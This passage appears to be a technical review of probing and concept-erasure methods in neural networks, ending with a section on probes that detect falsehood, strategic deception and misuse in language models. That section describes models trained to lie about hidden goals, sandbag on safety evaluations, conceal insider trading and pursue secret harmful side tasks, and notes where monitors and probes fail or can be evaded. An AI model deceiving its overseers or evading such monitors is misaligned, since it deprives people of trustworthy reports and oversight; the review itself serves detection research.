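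Word accuracy started so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the experimenters hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%. Random removal lowered it slightly less, to 57.46%. Information about phrase starts may therefore help BERT a little when it has to guess a word from context.

### Repeating the experiment with smaller edits

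INLP removed 738 of 768 directions to erase dependency labels, so it is hard to attribute the damage to the loss of the labels. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which remove at most one direction per class. For the three properties, INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions, while LEACE removed 41, 45 and 12.

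| Erased property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74% | 4.67% | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.60% | 4.86% | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95% | 90.21% | 90.18% | 93.95% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. By the original study's rule, this is not evidence that BERT uses those two. With LEACE, targeted removal did more damage every time, so the conclusion that BERT uses all three still holds.

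Erasing these properties with LEACE gives much lower estimates of how much BERT depends on them. Erasing dependency labels reduced performance by 87 points in the original study, but by 7 with LEACE. The drop shrank from 82 points to 23 for fine tags, and from 32 to 4 for coarse tags. Fine tags now matter most, rather than dependency labels.

Elazar and colleagues had noticed that erasing coarse tags mostly affects function words, with the model predicting "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a". This more detailed finding held up with LEACE, which lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 points but left accuracy on verbs unchanged.

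Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for phrase starts and ends, so the best-known example of a decodable but unused property still depends on the original experiment. But INLP's main fault is that it removes too much, which exaggerates damage, so this criticism weakens a finding of no damage less than it weakens the other results.

### Why INLP removes too much

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the activations for two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions centered at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

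The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't predict the class by itself. But it shares much of its noise with the first coordinate, so a probe can subtract it to cancel some of that noise. The difference in means points along (1, 0) and classifies 84% of examples correctly, while the best linear probe points along (1, −0.8) and classifies 95% correctly.

INLP removes the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), but the class averages differ along (1, 0), so part of that difference remains. A new probe along (0.8, 1) still classifies 68% of examples correctly. A second round removes this direction too, which leaves nothing because there are only two dimensions. INLP has then deleted the second coordinate along with the first, although the second coordinate by itself carried no information about the class.

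LEACE replaces the first coordinate with the best linear prediction of it from the second, mapping (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂). The classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than 50% accuracy. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also reduce accuracy to 50%, but it would change the activations more, by an average squared distance of 2 compared with 1.36 for LEACE.

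### How LEACE works

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if all classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. It also proves the converse.

Equal averages are enough because replacing each activation with the average of its class cannot increase a linear classifier's expected loss, since the loss is convex. If the averages are all equal, the classifier gives every example the same output after this replacement, so some constant guess is at least as good as the original classifier. Conversely, if the averages differ, putting a small weight on the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

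The theorem doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose one class takes the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other takes 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average 0, but a threshold at 0 still classifies two thirds of the examples correctly.

The smallest edit that makes the averages equal is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the overall average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlations. P then projects onto the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes only what is linearly related to the property. R-LACE, an earlier method, trains an eraser against a classifier that tries to recover the property, which takes about 100 times as long.

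The same paper repeated amnesic probing for coarse part-of-speech tags, erasing them from one layer of BERT at a time. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest loss at layer 11. Probes decoded the tags most accurately from earlier layers, so the layer where a property is easiest to decode need not be the one where it matters most.

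LEACE's edits are small enough to apply at every layer, whereas applying INLP at every layer would reduce a model's output to gibberish. The experimenter has to fit the edits in layer order, because each one changes the activations that reach the next layer. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 that guessing from token frequencies alone would give. Losing grammatical information should not by itself make a model worse than that, so the edits probably did other damage.

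### What can remain after erasure

Erasing a property across a whole dataset can leave it readable within subgroups. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this must happen when the property is associated with another label and that label is still linearly separable in the activations.

Their main example uses chest X-rays and image networks. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the X-rays that show a chest tube and in 11% of those that don't. Suppose that, along some direction, images with a collapsed lung score one unit higher than images without one, whether or not there is a tube. Images with a tube would then average 0.77 higher than images without a tube, because more of them show a collapsed lung. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so among images with the same diagnosis, those with a tube would now score 0.77 lower than those without. Anyone who knows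 the diagnosis could use this difference to detect the tube.

After LEACE, a linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 AUROC on the data used to fit the eraser. On new images with the same diagnosis, logistic regression reached 0.606, and the best attack, linear or nonlinear, reached 0.771. On face photographs, nonlinear classifiers recovered erased attributes even without knowledge of another label, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, compared with about 0.55 for linear classifiers.

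The later layers of a network are nonlinear and can combine an activation with related information, so they may still recover a property after linear erasure. If the erasure doesn't hurt the network's performance, that is evidence but not proof that the network doesn't need the property.

### Adding directions in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer language model, on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. The model received only lists of moves and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%. They then trained probes on its activations to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. When they changed the activations so that the nonlinear probe's output matched a different board,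 the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Accuracy rose from about 75% with the labels black and white to 99.6% with "mine" and "yours", meaning the pieces of the player about to move and those of the opponent. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so finding a piece's colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which no linear rule can do.

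Linear probes also made the intervention simpler. To turn a tile from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector to the activations at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.723 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. The direction therefore affects the model's predicted moves in the way the probe's labels suggest.

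The model's board representation does not explain everything the model does. In the second half of a game, the model often predicts correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes decodable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler ways to find legal moves when few tiles are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors per position.

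In smaller versions of the model, editing the same kind of representation can have no effect. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a one-layer model chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe read the board from its activations about as accurately as from the first layer of an eight-layer model, where accuracy was 91%. But editing that representation of the board in the one-layer model did not change its moves to match. In the eight-layer model, edits worked best in the middle layers. They had no effect in the last two, where probes were 99.5% accurate, presumably because the model had finished using the board by then.

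Probes for planning raise the same issue. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes on the agent's activations predict which squares it will step onto later and in which direction it will push boxes off them. Probes on the raw board serve as a baseline. The decoded plan could still be a by-product that the agent doesn't use to choose its moves, and the paper treats probing as only the first step of its analysis.

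### Testing directions in other networks

Researchers can also estimate the effect of adding a direction without editing anything. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced for image networks, starts with a linear probe for a concept such as "striped". It then computes the directional derivative of a class score f, such as the score for "zebra", along the probe's direction v:

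S = ∇f(h) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. Because the TCAV score is based on a derivative, it can't be used to predict the effect of a large step.

Inference-time intervention, a method from Kenneth Li and colleagues, edits the activations while the model generates text. It uses probes to find the attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) whose outputs best separate true from false answers, then shifts those outputs in the direction associated with true answers. This made LLaMA models more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

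*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why adding a direction and erasing one support different conclusions. If adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient in that context, but the edit may have bypassed the computation that normally produces the behaviour. If erasing a direction destroys the behaviour, the direction was necessary on the inputs tested, but another direction might compensate on other inputs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) adds that neither result shows how many dimensions the network uses. In its search for the subspace with the most effect on TruthfulQA answers, one to five dimensions worked best.

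A probe's direction can also mix parts that affect the network's output with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 16,384. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligns with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responds to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

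Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's True/False answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Over five repeats the gap was narrower, with 10.5% flipped for shared features and 5.9% for probe-only features. Some gap is expected anyway, because the shared features include only features that the answer is sensitive to. Removing probe-only features moved the probe's score the most but changed few answers, which is more informative than the gap.

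An intervention may fail because of a flaw in the probe. *Pretty Linear Liars* tested this with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had found a direction that changes the output. The experimenters took the activation for one person, say someone born in the 1980s, and copied its component along the probe's direction into the activation for someone born in the 1920s. If the model uses that direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the 1980s. With an unpenalised least-squares probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as without any edit. With an L2 penalty, it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically for such swaps.

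The unpenalised probe also made worse predictions on new names, so the experimenters could have noticed the problem from its prediction error. But in a small transformer trained on a simple random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data better than the penalised one (a squared error of 0.0004 against 0.005), and editing activations along its direction still had almost no effect. The paper therefore recommends choosing the penalty that makes interventions work best. Its analysis covers regression probes for numerical properties, so this procedure still needs testing for logistic regression.

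## Using probes to detect falsehood, deception and misuse

A language model can output a false statement even when a probe could detect from its activations that the statement is false. Training on human text rewards a model for repeating common misconceptions, and training on human ratings rewards answers that look right to the raters. AI safety researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of finding out what a model represents as true, regardless of what it outputs. Probes are a natural tool for this, but they need labeled examples. Although researchers can label simple facts, they most want to use probes on questions they can't answer themselves and on models that have a reason to mislead them.

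### Truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell built an early truth probe, SAPLMA, in 2023. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it isn't linear. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, to check that it hadn't just learned facts about each topic. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not".

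Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest how a truth probe can fail on negated statements. Most true statements about cities pair closely associated terms, such as "Paris" and "France", so a probe can do well by detecting that association. "The city of Paris is not in France" contains the same association but is false.

To separate truth from such cues, they wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and negated or reversed versions of them. They trained linear probes on LLaMA-2 models, mostly using the activation at the full stop. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as expected if this cancels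 cues like association.

Text probability alone can't explain the probes' transfer between datasets. Truth and the model's log probability correlated at 0.95 for ordinary statements about Spanish words, but at −0.89 for the negated versions. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets with a negative correlation. Adding the truth directions to the activations also changed whether the model labeled statements true or false. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that all their statements are uncontroversial, so their probes could be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true.

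*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason for a model to learn such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so telling true from false helps the model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data with this pattern first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones linearly.

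### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without truth labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and record the activation for each.
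2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word ends the text.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, minimising the average over all questions of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term gets smaller as the lower of the two probabilities approaches zero. With p(yes) = 0.9 and p(no) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5.

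Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

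In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana, let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

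In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classified film reviews as positive or negative, with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the probes learned her opinion on the questions those views affected.

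Farquhar and colleagues conclude that contrast-consistent search finds whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. A simpler method takes the difference between each pair of activations and classifies questions by the first principal component, the direction along which those differences vary most. By one estimate that Farquhar and colleagues cite, it is 97% to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. This fits their explanation and suggests that the contrast pairs account for most of the performance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by normalising within clusters of activations. That can help with distractions such as "Banana", but it doesn't establish whether the remaining direction represents what the model takes to be true or what some character would say.

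### Honesty instructions and quirky models

Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023, which includes a method related to probing for reading a property such as honesty from activations. The experimenter runs the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be untruthful, subtracts one activation from the other for each statement, and takes the first principal component of the differences as the honesty direction. Because the statements are identical, the direction can't depend on their content, but it may represent the instruction instead of honesty. A later test by Levy found that classifiers of this kind mostly separated recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

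A fairer test needs a model that gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could train a probe on prompts without "Bob" and check whether it still distinguished true from false answers on prompts with the name. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. Because the errors followed a simple rule triggered by a name, this result is only limited evidence that probes would work on a model that misleads people to achieve a goal.

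### Detecting strategic deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to detect deception rather than false statements. They used two training datasets. One paired true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, as in representation engineering, and the other contained short role-play scenarios in which a character either lies or tells the truth. They tested the probes in settings where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, and AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

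Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger it, and reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set this threshold. After they corrected it, the share caught fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold. The ordinary chats weren't about deception, so the 1% rate is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag an honest answer in a conversation about lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that the probe sometimes responded to the topic of deception.

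Later work suggests that "deception" covers several properties. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. They also wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Across ten test datasets, probes trained with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.721 for the best single alternative. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

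That last figure overstates how well the probes would do on new data, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe using the data they scored it on. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so part of the gain is real. In one example of why the instructions matter, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and the standard probe flagged a truthful answer about software problems as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies did not. They suggest that the standard probe may react to a speaker departing from an assigned role.

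Probes also transfer unevenly between situations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model confirmed or denied insider trading in answer to a question, 0.706 on written reports about the trades, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on the new situations reached 0.869 or more, so the activations contained the information. Yoo and Skapars raised the two lower scores to about 0.93 and 0.83 by using labels from the new situations to pick 8 to 15 principal components of the role-play data. When a language model chose the components from descriptions alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

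*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception signal transfers between languages and between model families. The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones (73 tokens against 43 on average), so the probe could easily distinguish them by length. Padding the honest prompts to the same length left transfer between languages intact but weakened transfer between model families.

### What the probes respond to

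A deception probe can score well by picking up on text that openly reveals the deception. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out telltale text, such as system prompts or written reasoning that mentioned the behaviour, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The experimenters also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words, a case where monitoring the text would fail. On these models, the sandbagging probe did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 when the text was left in. The bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74.

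von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for subtler shortcuts. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, each answer follows the system prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by detecting the character. In the second, true and false answers both follow the character's prompt. A third test sets truth against obedience: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is right but in the wrong format, or "[11]". The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

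| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty instructions, principal component (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honesty instructions, logistic regression (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
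| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly (von Klinski) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near zero means the probe ranks answers backwards, so these probes mostly treated obedient answers as true. The last probe avoids this because its training data includes questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on the characters is more informative because its training data included no such characters. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

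Whether these are failures depends on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie any statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because users see the same falsehood whether or not the model has adopted a character's beliefs. But if a model playing a flat-earther does adopt the character's beliefs, a probe that follows those beliefs is arguably working correctly.

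### Models trained to lie

The same difficulty affects models fine-tuned to lie. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to represent the sky as green, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason openly about a hidden behaviour and then deny it in their answers. One of these models takes the user to be a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate an English text about the user into French, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

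The detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had asked for the lies. Two earlier detectors fell to about 0.5, which is chance, on the trained models, while a new probe applied to the answer to "Did you lie?" reached 0.65. A language model reading the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

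Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on most of these models with more varied training data. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. In most, someone asks the model whether its earlier answer was accurate. They labeled a transcript as a falsehood only if the model contradicted a well-known fact or something established in the conversation, so they didn't have to guess what a particular model believes. Besides linear probes, they tested larger ones that combine many layers and tokens.

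On eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, the largest probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more on five, and 0.81, 0.83 and 0.63 on the other three. These figures aren't directly comparable with balanced accuracy, which depends on a threshold. A much simpler method, asking the model whether it answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No", did about as well. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so the probe has no proven advantage here.

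The probe did worst on a model trained to do badly at mathematics in English, with an AUROC of 0.63. This rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model doing so, which suggests that the model doesn't always represent itself as having the goal. Another model promoted a company only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials when the system prompt described the user as a free customer. An audit could miss a hidden goal if the model doesn't represent itself as having that goal during the audit.

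Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents that secretly pursue a harmful side task while doing ordinary work. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor. The monitors had access to the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so the result doesn't show that probes beat a monitor with access to both. Linear probes scored within 0.05 of larger probes on most large models, but on one, Kimi K3, they scored 0.89 while the larger probes scored 0.98.

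### Detecting misuse

Probes can also screen users' prompts for harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that a probe can score well on prompts from familiar sources and still do badly on prompts from a new one. Wang and colleagues trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the last layer of Gemma 3 4B to separate harmful from harmless prompts. It was 99.6% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources but only 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection in which every request is harmful, so it missed about 70% of them at its original threshold. The paper doesn't report whether another threshold would have caught more.

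A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original sources, mostly above 95%, so the original test was too easy to show that the activations added anything. Another test used harmful prompts rewritten so that, for example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Gemma 3 4B still flagged about three quarters of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmful. Rephrasing them in a different style reduced this to 17%, so the probe had relied heavily on how people phrase harmful requests.

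Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data includes harmless questions about security, such as how a past breach happened, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that a request is about security.

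Long inputs caused the most trouble. The standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request hidden in a large body of code hardly affects the result. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still −0.999. Using the highest token score instead catches the request, but among hundreds of thousands of tokens, some harmless passage is also likely to score high. The selected design first passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages as the score.

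| Detector | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| The same, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
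| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe's training data contained no long inputs.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, using the probe's classification when its score was clearly high or low and Gemini 2.5 Flash's otherwise. The combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, and every detector they tested remained vulnerable to deliberate attempts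 to evade detection.

### Methods that need no labelled property

All these probes require someone to name a property and collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so a classifier built on those features might need fewer examples or pick up fewer accidental cues. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using small datasets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. Classifiers built on the features sometimes beat ordinary probes on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. The features can still suggest what a probe has picked up, though simpler methods found accidental cues about as well.

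Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic presented in May 2026, turn an activation into a written description and then try to reconstruct the activation from it. The researcher doesn't have to name a property in advance, so a description can include something they had not thought to look for. But a description has no threshold or measured false-alarm rate. If it suggests that a model is hiding a goal, a researcher can collect labelled examples and train a probe to check every conversation for that goal.
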